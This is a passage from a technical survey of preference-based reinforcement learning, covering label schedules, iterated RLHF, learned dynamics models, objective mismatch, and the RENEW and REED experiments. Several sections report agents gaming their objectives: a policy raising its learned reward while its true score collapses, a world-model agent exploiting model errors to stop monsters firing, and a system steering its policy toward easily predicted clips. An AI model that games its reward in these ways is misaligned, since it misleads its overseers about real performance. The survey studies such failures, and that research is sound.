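Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences. They trained PEBBLE with the same total number of labels on three schedules: equal sessions, sessions that started twice as large and shrank, and sessions that started half as large and grew. A program provided the preference labels without errors, and they ran each version ten times. In most of the environments, neither changing schedule did much better than equal sessions.

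This fits the square-root rule, under which being off by a factor of two near the optimum makes little difference. The test also began after PEBBLE's exploration phase, which may have reduced the need to choose the early sessions carefully. It provides little evidence about much larger differences, such as collecting every label at the start.

A newer experiment suggests that the best schedule depends on the rest of the system. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had a program rate single clips, with more frequent ratings early in training. They also changed how the system chose clips, favouring a mixture of high and low predicted rewards. In two of three robot tasks, the agent did about as well with only one of these changes as with both. Using both gave small but consistent improvements. But the same rating schedule made the competing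 methods, including PEBBLE, perform worse.

Another option is to ask for feedback when progress stalls. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) had a simulated robot arm request a corrective action if its performance fell or had not improved for some time. The arm learned to pick up a cube every time, using 13.2% of its query budget. An arm that asked at random moments did equally well with 12.6%. Muraleedharan and J H suggest that the task was too simple for timing to matter, since almost any correction helped. They tested only one task, and corrections give different information from preferences.

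The batched algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, which asks for labels only once it has gathered enough information, needs at most this many batches over T rounds:

$$\frac{d}{\log(1+C)}\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{TB^2}{\lambda d}\Big)$$

Here d is the number of reward features, B limits the size of a trajectory's total features, λ is a small constant that stabilises the fit, and 1 + C is the factor by which the information measure must grow before a new batch starts. With ten features, B and λ near 1 and a factor of 2, this allows about 100 batches in 10,000 rounds and about 166 in a million. Raising the factor from 2 to 4 halves the number of batches but increases the bound on the agent's losses by about 41%. The batches get further apart as the reward estimate improves. Christiano and colleagues also spaced their labels further apart during training, but they based the timing on elapsed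 time rather than information.

### Repeated rounds of labels

Most recent experiments on updating reward models use language models, where the policy writes answers and a labeller compares them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers rarely train production systems in a single pass and instead keep updating both the preference data and the reward models.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds, using a small language model with 410 million parameters as the policy. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model labelled them in place of a human. The researchers then trained a new reward model and used it to train the policy for 6,000 steps.

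After one round, the policy could raise its learned reward while its true score collapsed. With more rounds, the two scores moved closer together, but the gains flattened after the third. Training each reward model on all the labels so far, including those for answers from earlier policies, worked better than using only the newest 1,000 or a mixed sample of the same size.

The version that used only the newest labels shows that fresh labels help. Its reward model had 1,000 labels in both the first and fourth rounds, and the policy restarted from the same point each time, yet the fourth round went much better. The likely reason is that the later labels compared answers closer to those the policy went on to produce. However, Wolf and colleagues did not compare four rounds with a single round of 4,000 labels, so the experiment can't show whether spreading out a fixed number of labels is better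 than collecting them all at once.

Restarting the policy each round also mattered. When training continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had already exploited a faulty reward model was hard to correct, even with a better reward model. An outdated reward model can therefore do damage that a later update will not undo, and the square-root rule does not account for this.

Retraining from scratch more often takes more computing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a periodic method that restarts both the reward model and the policy each time and trains them on all the data so far. According to the paper, shorter periods improve performance more but soon make the computing burdensome. With N equal periods, the method processes (N + 1)/2 times as much data as a single pass would, which is 5.5 times for 10 periods and 10.5 for 20. The paper's own algorithm avoids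 this repeated processing by updating the existing models a little as each batch of choices arrives.

### Refitting without new labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps the original labels but refits the reward model as the policy changes. Each refit gives more weight to labelled answers that the current policy is likely to write. When summarising posts, a one-billion-parameter language model won 59.7% of comparisons after ordinary training, 68.6% with two rounds of reward fitting and 74.9% with five. Another model judged the comparisons, and the figures come from a single run. The extra rounds may also have given the policy more training, which could explain part of the gain.

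The same paper varied the interval between refits. Longer intervals gave better final scores, and refitting after every 10,000 samples did significantly worse than waiting longer, possibly because the policy's value function is inaccurate just after the reward model changes and the policy learns from bad estimates until the value function catches up. If training had to stop early, though, a shorter interval could be better.

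Some methods refit the reward model far more often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward model after training the policy on each batch, and gives it the policy's internal activations as an extra input. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also updates its reward model on the policy's latest answers, with no new human labels. Its comparisons include a reward model that never changes and one that keeps training on old preference data. These comparisons test which data to use for the updates, but not how often to make them.

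### How often to refit the dynamics

*MBMF* (Bansal, Calandra and colleagues, 2017) ran a controlled test comparing updates to a learned dynamics model after every run, every five runs and every ten. The agent used the model to predict how well each policy would do, then corrected these predictions with results from the real system. It knew the cost function, so it needed no human labels. The table gives the average final cost, where lower is better.

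| Task | Every run | Every 5 runs | Every 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point past obstacles | 9.80 | 8.34 | 7.50 |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 46.38 | 49.25 | 51.36 |

The update interval that worked best on the first task worked worst on the second. Bansal and colleagues explain that a dynamics model trained on little data can change a lot between updates and misdirect the search for a policy, but if updates are too rare, the agent wastes what it has learned. The physics was fixed in both tasks, so fixed physics alone does not justify freezing the dynamics model. The agent must also have collected enough data, which neither agent had at the start.

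### Two timescales

In these experiments, one learner had to adapt while another kept changing. Two-timescale stochastic approximation, which Vivek Borkar analysed in 1997, studies this situation mathematically. Let π stand for the policy's parameters and θ for the reward model's. At update n, each learner takes a noisy step:

$$\pi_{n+1}=\pi_n+a_n\,(\text{policy step}),\qquad \theta_{n+1}=\theta_n+b_n\,(\text{reward step})$$

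The policy's step size $a_n$ and the reward model's step size $b_n$ both shrink towards zero, slowly enough that each learner can still move any distance from its starting point but fast enough that the noise averages out. The ratio $b_n/a_n$ must also shrink to zero. For example, with $a_n=n^{-0.6}$ and $b_n=n^{-1}$, the reward model's step size is about one fortieth of the policy's after 10,000 updates. The reward then stays almost fixed while the policy adapts to it, so the policy has nearly finished adapting before the reward changes much.

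Both learners converge under three main conditions:

- For any fixed reward model, the policy's updates settle on a single policy, and that policy changes smoothly as the reward model changes.
- The reward model's updates would settle if the policy were always at that point.
- The parameters stay bounded, and the noise has an average of zero and limited variance.

The garden robot can violate the first condition. Suppose a detour round the flowers is worth 2.5 after discounting, and the direct route is worth 2.8 minus a penalty p for crossing them. If p is 0.29, the robot should go straight through, but if p is 0.31, it should take the detour. A small change in the reward model therefore changes the whole route. Adding a bonus for varied actions, as many learning algorithms do, makes the switch gradual. With deep networks, training may still produce different policies depending on the starting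 parameters.

In the theory, the reward model learns slowly so that the policy has time to adapt, a reason that would hold even if labels were free. The theory slows a learner by making each update smaller. Refitting a reward model from scratch every few weeks is infrequent, but it can change the reward abruptly, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The theory has little relevance to a dynamics model trained on a fixed set of transitions. That model's training doesn't depend on the policy or the reward, so it can finish first. The theory becomes relevant if the current policy collects the transitions, because each learner then affects the other's data.

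### One problem inside another

A bilevel formulation also puts the policy on the faster clock, but by treating its training as a problem inside the reward model's:

$$\min_\theta\;F\big(\theta,\pi^*(\theta)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi^*(\theta)=\arg\max_\pi J(\pi;\theta)$$

For each reward model θ, the inner problem finds the policy π* with the highest predicted reward. The outer problem then adjusts θ to reduce F, the error in predicting labels on clips from that policy. The derivative of F has two parts:

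$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{\partial\pi^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\pi}$$

The first part describes how changing the reward model affects its predictions on the current clips. The second describes how that change affects the policy, and so the clips it produces. Systems that simply alternate between updating the two learners, such as PEBBLE, use only the first part.

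This justifies updating the reward model less often if each outer step needs an accurate solution to the inner problem. Standard guarantees also require that solution to be unique and to change smoothly with θ. These properties usually come from assuming that the inner problem is strongly convex, which training a neural-network policy is not. Including the second part of the derivative is also risky, because the system can reduce F by steering the policy towards clips whose labels are easy to predict, whether or not people like the behaviour in them.

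In practice, designers set the frequencies by hand. *SENIOR* (2025), for example, has separate settings for how often to ask people questions and how often to run its bilevel optimisation.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the label schedule and the dynamics schedule independently in one system while keeping the number of labels fixed. The PEBBLE experiments had no dynamics model, and Bansal and colleagues used no labels in theirs. Liu and colleagues froze MoP-RL's dynamics model but did not report a comparison in which it kept learning.

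The closest evidence is Pace and colleagues' comparison of PbOP with Sim-OPRL, but the two methods differed in both data and update schedules. A cleaner test would give both versions the same new transitions and let only one retrain its dynamics model before the labels ran out.

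## What goes wrong when the learned dynamics are inaccurate?

REGIME and MoP-RL both finish training the dynamics model before collecting any human feedback. Any remaining errors in the model affect every later step, from choosing clips to finding the final policy. Even a few errors can do a lot of damage, because a planner selects for the highest predicted reward and some errors raise that prediction.

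### How a planner finds the errors that pay

As in the simulation lemma, small errors accumulate along a rollout. Suppose the garden robot's dynamics model predicts each move correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes. All 20 steps of an imagined drive are then correct 82% of the time. With 95% accuracy per move, this drops to 36%. After the first mistake, the model also has to predict from a square where the real robot would not be.

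Errors also grow with rollout length in models that predict video. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for robot arms inside such a model. When rollouts grew from 128 to 512 frames, a standard measure of the visual difference between predicted and real frames roughly doubled, from 0.047 to 0.091. To reduce how much the model had to predict, some rollouts were started just before the points where the arm tended to fail, which raised the average success rate on two groups of tasks from 79.7% to 82.5%. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a different robot model, which ranked actions reliably only five to ten steps ahead, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A planner that used only predicted states rarely completed them. Observing the real outcome after each step helped a little, and giving the planner nearby subgoals helped most.

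Planning also turns random errors into a consistent overestimate. If 100 policies are all truly worth 2, and a model estimates each one's value with an independent random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest estimate will typically be about 3.25. With 10,000 policies, it will be about 3.9. The planner picks the policy with the highest estimate, so a more thorough search widens the gap between the estimated and true value of its choice. A model-free agent would correct this overestimate because it learns from what really happens, but an agent that plans in a fixed model would not.

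When the learned dynamics are inaccurate, a policy can score well in the model by using its errors, then fail in the real environment. Researchers call this model exploitation. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the work, reports that when the researchers turned the model's randomness down almost to zero, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Policies trained there usually got the perfect score of 2,100 in the model, but did worse in the real game than random moves, which scored about 210. More randomness made such tricks harder to find, but too much made the game too hard to learn.

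Jiang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Their model sometimes predicted a successful grasp when the real arm missed, and during training the success rate inside the model could keep rising while success outside it lagged behind.

### Why a more accurate model is still exploitable

The authors of *RENEW*, with others, had already studied whether a better model would solve the problem. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation by how a model ranks policies. Let $J$ be a policy's value under the true dynamics and $\hat J$ its value under the learned dynamics, with the same reward in both. The learned dynamics are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

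$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

They prove that such a pair exists for every learned model except those that rank all policies exactly as the real environment does. The theorem also excludes the trivial case in which every policy has the same value under the true dynamics or under the learned ones. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously.

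The proof treats a policy as a set of adjustable probabilities. Each policy has a direction of adjustment that raises its true value fastest and a direction that raises its predicted value fastest. If the two directions match for every policy, true and predicted value must rank policies the same way, which is the hard part to prove. If they differ for some policy, a small adjustment to it can raise the predicted value while lowering the true one, and the policies before and after the adjustment form an exploitable pair. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this, because it can still make small adjustments among them.

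An imperfect reward can be safer when the agent chooses from a short, fixed list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under mild conditions, any finite list of policies has an imperfect reward that never reverses their true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that no such guarantee exists for dynamics. The counterexample is less alarming than this sounds, because its three policies keep the same order under any dynamics, so no model could mislead an agent choosing among them.

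The theorem also says nothing about how large the reversals are, and a tiny one hardly matters. The paper therefore asks when the two models can disagree by more than ε in both directions. With rewards between 0 and 1, and $e_P$ again the largest share of probability that the model misplaces, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,e_P)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/e_P}}{2}$$

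For an $e_P$ of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it about ninefold, to 101 steps, with the same tolerance requires an $e_P$ 100 times smaller, or 0.0001. The formula comes from Lobel and Parr's bound and is exact in the worst case. Most models will do better than the worst case, but a designer who has only the model cannot tell by how much.

The paper also shows that whenever faulty dynamics reverse the ranking of two policies, some faulty reward would reverse the same two under the true dynamics. If the robot keeps driving into a hedge, someone debugging it may therefore be unable to tell from its behaviour alone whether the error is in the learned reward or the learned dynamics.

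### When people judge impossible clips

In MoP-RL, Sim-OPRL and DROPJ, people judge clips that come from the dynamics model, so its errors can affect the reward labels too. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a maze. Both start at the same square and end at the goal. One takes seven steps along the corridors, and the other takes three because it passes through a wall. A person asked which clip does the task better may well choose the shorter one.

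That answer is a sensible statement of what the person wants, since arriving sooner would be better. But the reward model scores states and actions, and the move into the wall appears only in the preferred clip, so training may raise the reward for that move. The labels train only the reward, so the dynamics model doesn't change. In the garden, the robot would then drive into the real hedge and stay where it was. If the learned reward for that move were high enough, the robot would keep driving into it.

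The separation causes part of this problem, because a labeller who notices the impossible move has no way to correct the dynamics model that produced it. DROPJ's labellers could skip such pairs, which keeps bad clips out of the reward data but leaves the dynamics model unchanged.

The maze clips are an illustration, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not test how people would answer. The risk also depends on where the clips come from. A system that shows people only real recordings, as OPRL does, can't show them a robot passing through a wall.

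### Pessimism and its price

The usual defence is the one in Sim-OPRL, a penalty wherever several dynamics models disagree. If $u(s,a)$ measures their disagreement about a state and action, the system plans with the reduced reward

$$\hat R(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A stricter version ends an imagined rollout as soon as the disagreement passes a threshold.

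A short derivation shows why this works. Let $U(\pi)$ be a bound on how far the model's estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ can be from the true value. An agent that simply picks the highest estimate can fall short of the best policy π* by $U(\pi^*)+U(\hat\pi)$, where π̂ is the policy it picks. The second term can be huge, since the search favours policies with large errors. If the agent instead picks the policy with the highest $\hat J-U$, then

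$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)-U(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi^*)-U(\pi^*)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-2U(\pi^*)$$

Only the uncertainty about the best policy remains. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this as replacing coverage of all policies with coverage of a single one. Recordings of one good route to the charger are enough, even if there are none from the rest of the garden. In Pace and colleagues' toy problem, scores fell when they removed the penalty from the final policy. Scores also fell when they removed it from the rollouts that supplied the questions, because some questions then concerned places where the model was unreliable anyway.

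The argument depends on the penalty being large wherever the model is wrong. But networks trained on much the same data can make the same mistake, and a penalty based on their disagreement would then be small.

Pessimism also discourages the agent from trying anything the data do not cover, however good it might be. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate this with the equivalent of two slot machines. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. Their models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second machine, so an agent penalized heavily enough for that disagreement plays only the first. An agent without the penalty tries the second machine and then keeps to the better one. Suppose it tries the second machine for five of its 100 plays. Compared with playing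 only the first machine, it wins two fewer times on average if the second pays out 10% of the time, but about 90 times instead of 50 if the second pays out 90% of the time.

Their full algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this idea to simulated robots and other control tasks. Across 33 datasets it did about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and on the more realistic tasks it did best when the recordings showed poor behaviour. It keeps some caution by cutting off a rollout when its models' predictions differ too much. It also adapts by observing rewards as it acts. An agent trained from human feedback would have to get those rewards from its reward model, which may also be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

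Nobody has a general rule for how strong the penalty should be. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to score how unreliable a predicted video was, and reduced the reward in proportion to that score. A strength of 0.3 worked best on two groups of robot tasks, and 1 worked best on the third, where errors built up faster. They found these settings by testing policies in the benchmark, which a hospital with only old records could not do. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats the choice of threshold as an open question, since a strict one discards useful imagined experience and a loose one admits states that the model cannot predict. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that pessimism may harm generalisation, citing evidence that agents generalise better when their data cover more states and actions.

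### Accurate in the wrong places

Some errors in a dynamics model matter much more than others. The robot has four actions in each of the garden's 25 squares, so the model has to predict the results of 100 moves. Suppose its only error is to predict that the robot can drive through the hedge beside the charger. The model is 99% accurate, but it sends the robot into the hedge. Another model is wrong about ten moves, all in a corner that no good route enters, and its errors don't create a false shortcut. It still gets the robot to the charger, although it is only 90% accurate.

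Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A dynamics model is trained to make the observed transitions as probable as possible, but the model that does this best may not be the one that leads to the most reward. To demonstrate this, they took a trained model of a cart balancing a pole and searched for changes to its last layer alone, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the model's predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood of held-out transitions rose slightly.

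They produced that failure on purpose, so it shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Their other evidence is more worrying. They trained 1,000 models of the same task in the ordinary way and found no clear relationship between reward and accuracy on data from the full range of states. Higher accuracy tended to go with higher reward when they measured accuracy on expert runs, which stay close to where a good policy goes.

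One remedy, which Lambert and colleagues also tried, is to give more weight to transitions near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but weighting too narrowly made the model predict badly as soon as the cart strayed a little. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, and that depends on the reward. A learner that must finish learning the dynamics before the first label arrives has no way to determine whether the hedge by the charger matters more than the corner. The only solution I can find in the label-saving theorems is to explore thoroughly enough to get both right.

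Another remedy is to stop learning the dynamics separately from the reward. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained the dynamics model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from predicted ones, the model learns to produce transitions that the classifier labels as real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the classifier labels the predictions as false. Because the reward now influences the dynamics model, a model trained for one user may work badly for the next, which would undermine the plan to share one model among many users.

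Researchers first measured this mismatch in small models, but it persists in large ones. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed proposed fixes in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *World-in-World* (2025) compared large video models by how well they helped agents complete tasks. It found that realistic images did not guarantee success, and that how closely the predicted video followed the agent's actions mattered more.

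A less drastic option is to keep the two learners separate but collect more transitions once the policy is partly trained. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, when the model was trained on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy, the finished policy succeeded 75.8% of the time, averaged over two groups of tasks. Adding 1,000 more trajectories from the original policy raised this to 77.5%. When the extra 1,000 came from the partly trained policy instead, the success rate was 82.5%. Such a system still has separate data and parameters for the reward and the dynamics, but it no longer finishes learning the dynamics first.

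### Unexplored places and changing worlds

Reward-free exploration avoids the mismatch by making the model accurate everywhere the robot can go. The method of Jin and colleagues needs a number of episodes that grows with the square of the number of states. Adding a wheelbarrow that can stand on any of the garden's 25 squares raises the number of states from 25 to 625, which makes the square of that number 625 times larger. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* calls this kind of bound unacceptably large in practice. If only the best policy's value function is linear, exploration can take exponentially many samples.

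The required number of episodes grows with the square of the number of states, S, partly because the guarantee covers every possible reward at once. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) distinguishes this from a weaker guarantee, which covers only rewards that are fixed before the agent explores, even though the agent doesn't know them. The weaker guarantee needs fewer episodes by a factor of S. It may not apply directly to a reward learned from people, because that reward depends on which clips they saw, and the clips may depend on the exploration.

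Exploring everything includes exploring the dangerous parts. The apple-arena project took 160 hours of human time to do this safely in a small simulated space. Some events are too rare or too terrible to collect on purpose. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person.

A dynamics model that was accurate at first can become wrong after deployment. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a model fitted closely to the current policy's data is often acceptable for a single fixed task, but becomes a serious weakness when the environment changes. Learning rewards separately from dynamics helps here. If rain makes the garden slippery, the robot can retrain its dynamics model and keep every label, as long as the owner wants the same things in wet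 weather.

A harder case arises when the environment changes in response to the agent. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas which argued that a policy based on a model of how people behave can fail once people adapt to the policy. Suppose recordings made before a delivery robot is introduced show pedestrians waiting at the kerb for vehicles to pass. Once pedestrians learn that the robot always stops for them, they walk out in front of it. The designers can't record this reaction beforehand, however much they explore, because the policy that causes it does not exist yet.

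### Should people label the dynamics after all?

If people can see at a glance that a robot has driven through a wall, perhaps they should be able to tell the dynamics model so. *RENEW*'s labels, which mark the more realistic of two clips, are a way to do this. For a clip σ, the log-likelihood that takes the place of the total reward, and the prediction that follows from it, are

$$\ell_\phi(\sigma)=\sum_t\log\hat P_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_\phi(A)-\ell_\phi(B))}}$$

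The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but it now trains φ, the parameters of the dynamics model. If each clip shows a single move, as in the experiments, the formula simplifies to $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the model's probabilities for the two outcomes. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through a hedge and 0.3 to staying put. It predicts that a person will call staying put more realistic one time in three. A vote for staying put adds 1.10 to the loss, and training moves probability towards that outcome.

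This method can learn the wrong probabilities when outcomes are random. The garden robot's wheels slip one time in ten, so minimizing the loss gives the right probabilities only if people call the successful move more realistic nine times in ten. If people sensibly picked the likelier outcome every time, the model would learn that the wheels never slip.

*RENEW* needed about a million labels to learn dynamics from scratch, which supports the original case for learning dynamics from unlabelled experience. It needed far fewer to repair a model that was already mostly right. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained three networks on 500 maze transitions each, then chose starting squares with a probability proportional to the networks' disagreement. The model generated four possible outcomes of a move from each square, and a program standing in for a person picked the most realistic, which gave three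 pairwise labels. After each of three rounds, the system retrained the networks and measured their disagreement again. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze | Before repair | 1,600 untargeted labels | 1,600 targeted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 by 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 by 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
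| 20 by 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the 10 by 10 maze, targeted labels removed 77% of the errors and untargeted labels removed 45%. In the two largest mazes, the confidence intervals of the two methods overlap. Targeting also seems to protect what the model has already learned. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 untargeted labels raised a pretrained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while targeted labels reduced it to 0.026. On two control tasks with continuous states, however, untargeted labels did better when both methods made many small training updates. Disagreement between the networks probably predicted their errors less well on those tasks.

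Even 1,600 labels seem like a lot compared with letting the robot try the moves itself. A 10 by 10 maze has at most 400 combinations of square and action, so the model was wrong about at most 50 of them. Nothing in this maze is random, so a robot that could try each of those moves once would learn its correct outcome. The labels make sense only where the robot can't try the move, because it would be dangerous or because nobody can collect more data.

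The experiment also left out the planner. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and disagreement but did not train a policy in the repaired mazes. The remaining 2.8% of errors could still include a gap in a wall that leads straight to the goal.

The feedback also came from a program rather than a person. The program knew the true dynamics and always chose the outcome closest to the true one. People are good at spotting an object that passes through a wall, but they could hardly tell from a few clips whether wheels slip 10% or 12% of the time. The most practical use of such feedback may be during ordinary reward labelling, where the labeller would first mark any clip that shows something impossible and then compare the rest. DROPJ's quick safety questions worked in a similar way. *RENEW* did not test this combination, so it is unclear how many impossible clips a labeller would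 have to mark before the dynamics model improved.

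## Should the reward model share what the dynamics model has learned?

MoP-RL's reward network learns only from labels, so it has to learn from them both which situations are alike and which ones people want. A reward model that shared some weights with a dynamics model could learn which situations are alike without human judgements.

The reward model and the dynamics model can share weights and still learn from different data. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that labels are a very inefficient way to teach dynamics, so it makes sense to keep using transitions for that. But with only 50 labels, a large reward network can fit them in many ways, most of which will be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged. If the two models share weights, training on unlabelled transitions makes some of these fits more likely than others.

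### How REED works

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple tested this idea in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2023). Their method, REED (rewards encoding environment dynamics), adds a prediction task to PEBBLE.

A state encoder turns each state into a list of numbers, called its representation. An action encoder does the same for each action, and another network combines the two into a single representation z. One linear layer uses z to predict the representation of the next state, and another uses it to compute the reward:

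$$z=f(s,a),\qquad \hat z_{\text{next}}=Wz,\qquad \hat r(s,a)=\tanh(w\cdot z)$$

The tanh function keeps the reward between −1 and 1. At each labelling session, REED does the following:

1. Train the encoders and the prediction layer on the transitions the agent has stored.
2. Copy the encoders into the reward model.
3. Request labels for the pairs of clips that three reward networks disagree about most.
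4. Fit the reward model to the labels, which also adjusts its copy of the encoders.

A labeller who gives 50 labels on pairs of 50-step clips sees at most 5,000 steps. On the walking task, the agent has taken about 200,000 steps by the last session, and the encoders can learn from all of them. The agent never plans with the predictions, so they serve only to shape z.

### Why one label might cover more cases

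The garden robot can enter a planted square from the north or from the south. A reward network that knows nothing about the dynamics may need separate labels to learn that the owner minds both. But both moves end on the same square, so a representation that predicts the next state well will tend to give them similar values, z₁ and z₂. Before the tanh, their rewards can differ by at most

$$|w\cdot z_1-w\cdot z_2|\;\le\;\|w\|\,\|z_1-z_2\|$$

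If the two representations are close, a label that lowers the reward for one move also lowers it for the other. The prediction task encourages them to be close but doesn't guarantee it, because z can also contain details that the prediction layer ignores.

REGIME's bound gives a rough idea of the possible saving in human feedback. Giving each combination of square and action in the garden its own weight takes 100 features. If the owner cares only about where the robot ends up, 25 are enough, one for each square. The bound is quadratic in the number of features, so this reduces it by a factor of 16. REGIME needs someone to supply the features, whereas REED is meant to learn them from transitions.

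This reasoning assumes that people judge outcomes, as Metcalf and colleagues suspect they do. Sharing what the dynamics model has learned would help less if the owner objected to an action itself, such as accelerating noisily when a quieter acceleration would leave the robot in the same place.

### How many labels REED saved

Metcalf and colleagues tested REED on simulated walking and running robots and on robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each version. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. The score is the agent's true reward divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training. It can exceed 1, and faster learning raises it.

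REED has two variants, which differ in how they train the predictions. The distillation variant trains the model to make each prediction as similar as possible to the true next representation. The contrastive variant trains it to pick the true next representation out of a group of candidates.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 200 | PEBBLE, 500 | PEBBLE, 1,000 | REED distillation, 50 | REED contrastive, 50 |
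|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Running | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.83 (disputed) |

Unlike the MoP-RL experiments, the REED experiments varied the number of labels, so they can show a saving. On the running task, 50 labels with the better variant of REED did about as well as 200 with PEBBLE. On two-legged walking they did better than 200 but not as well as 500, and on four-legged walking they did better than 500. Metcalf and colleagues state in their abstract that 50 labels match existing approaches with 500 on all three tasks, but their figures support this only for four-legged walking.

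The 0.83 needs checking too. The paper's main results table lists 0.31 for the contrastive variant on that task, which is worse than PEBBLE, and 0.83 for a competing method, Meta-Reward-Net. But the appendix lists 0.83 for contrastive REED, and so does the table in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 workshop version, which did not include Meta-Reward-Net. Someone most likely swapped the two entries in the main table.

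The averages seem to include the swap too, because they match the printed figures. Correcting the swap would raise contrastive REED's average over all tasks from 0.64 to 0.69 and lower Meta-Reward-Net's from 0.57 to 0.52. Even if the 0.31 is right, the distillation variant scored 0.65 on the same task.

REED also helped when some labels were wrong. On two-legged walking with 500 labels, a tenth of them reversed, PEBBLE scored 0.61 and contrastive REED scored 0.81.

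The savings were smaller when the agent's experience was less varied. The workshop paper also added REED to a version of Christiano and colleagues' older method. On the running task with 50 labels, that method scored 0.50 without REED and 0.44 or 0.47 with it. Metcalf and colleagues blame slow learning, which left too little variety in the agent's transitions.

### What the controls rule out

REED adds the prediction task to PEBBLE and replaces its reward network with one that encodes states and actions separately. To distinguish the effects of these two changes, Metcalf and colleagues also ran PEBBLE with the new network but no prediction task.

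| Task and labels | PEBBLE | New network only | REED contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Four-legged walking, 250 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Pressing a button, 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole, 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

For the walking robots, the whole improvement came from the prediction task. For the robot arm, the new network alone did at least as well as REED, except on the sweeping task with 10,000 labels, where REED did slightly better. The arm results therefore do not show that learning the dynamics helped. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the new network makes no meaningful difference, which fits the walking tasks better than the arm tasks, though the scores vary a lot between runs.

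Perhaps any extra training on unlabelled experience would have helped. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with agents that see images. They replaced the prediction task with one that trained the encoder to give an image and a slightly altered copy of it similar representations. This task uses the same unlabelled images but contains no information about what follows from an action.

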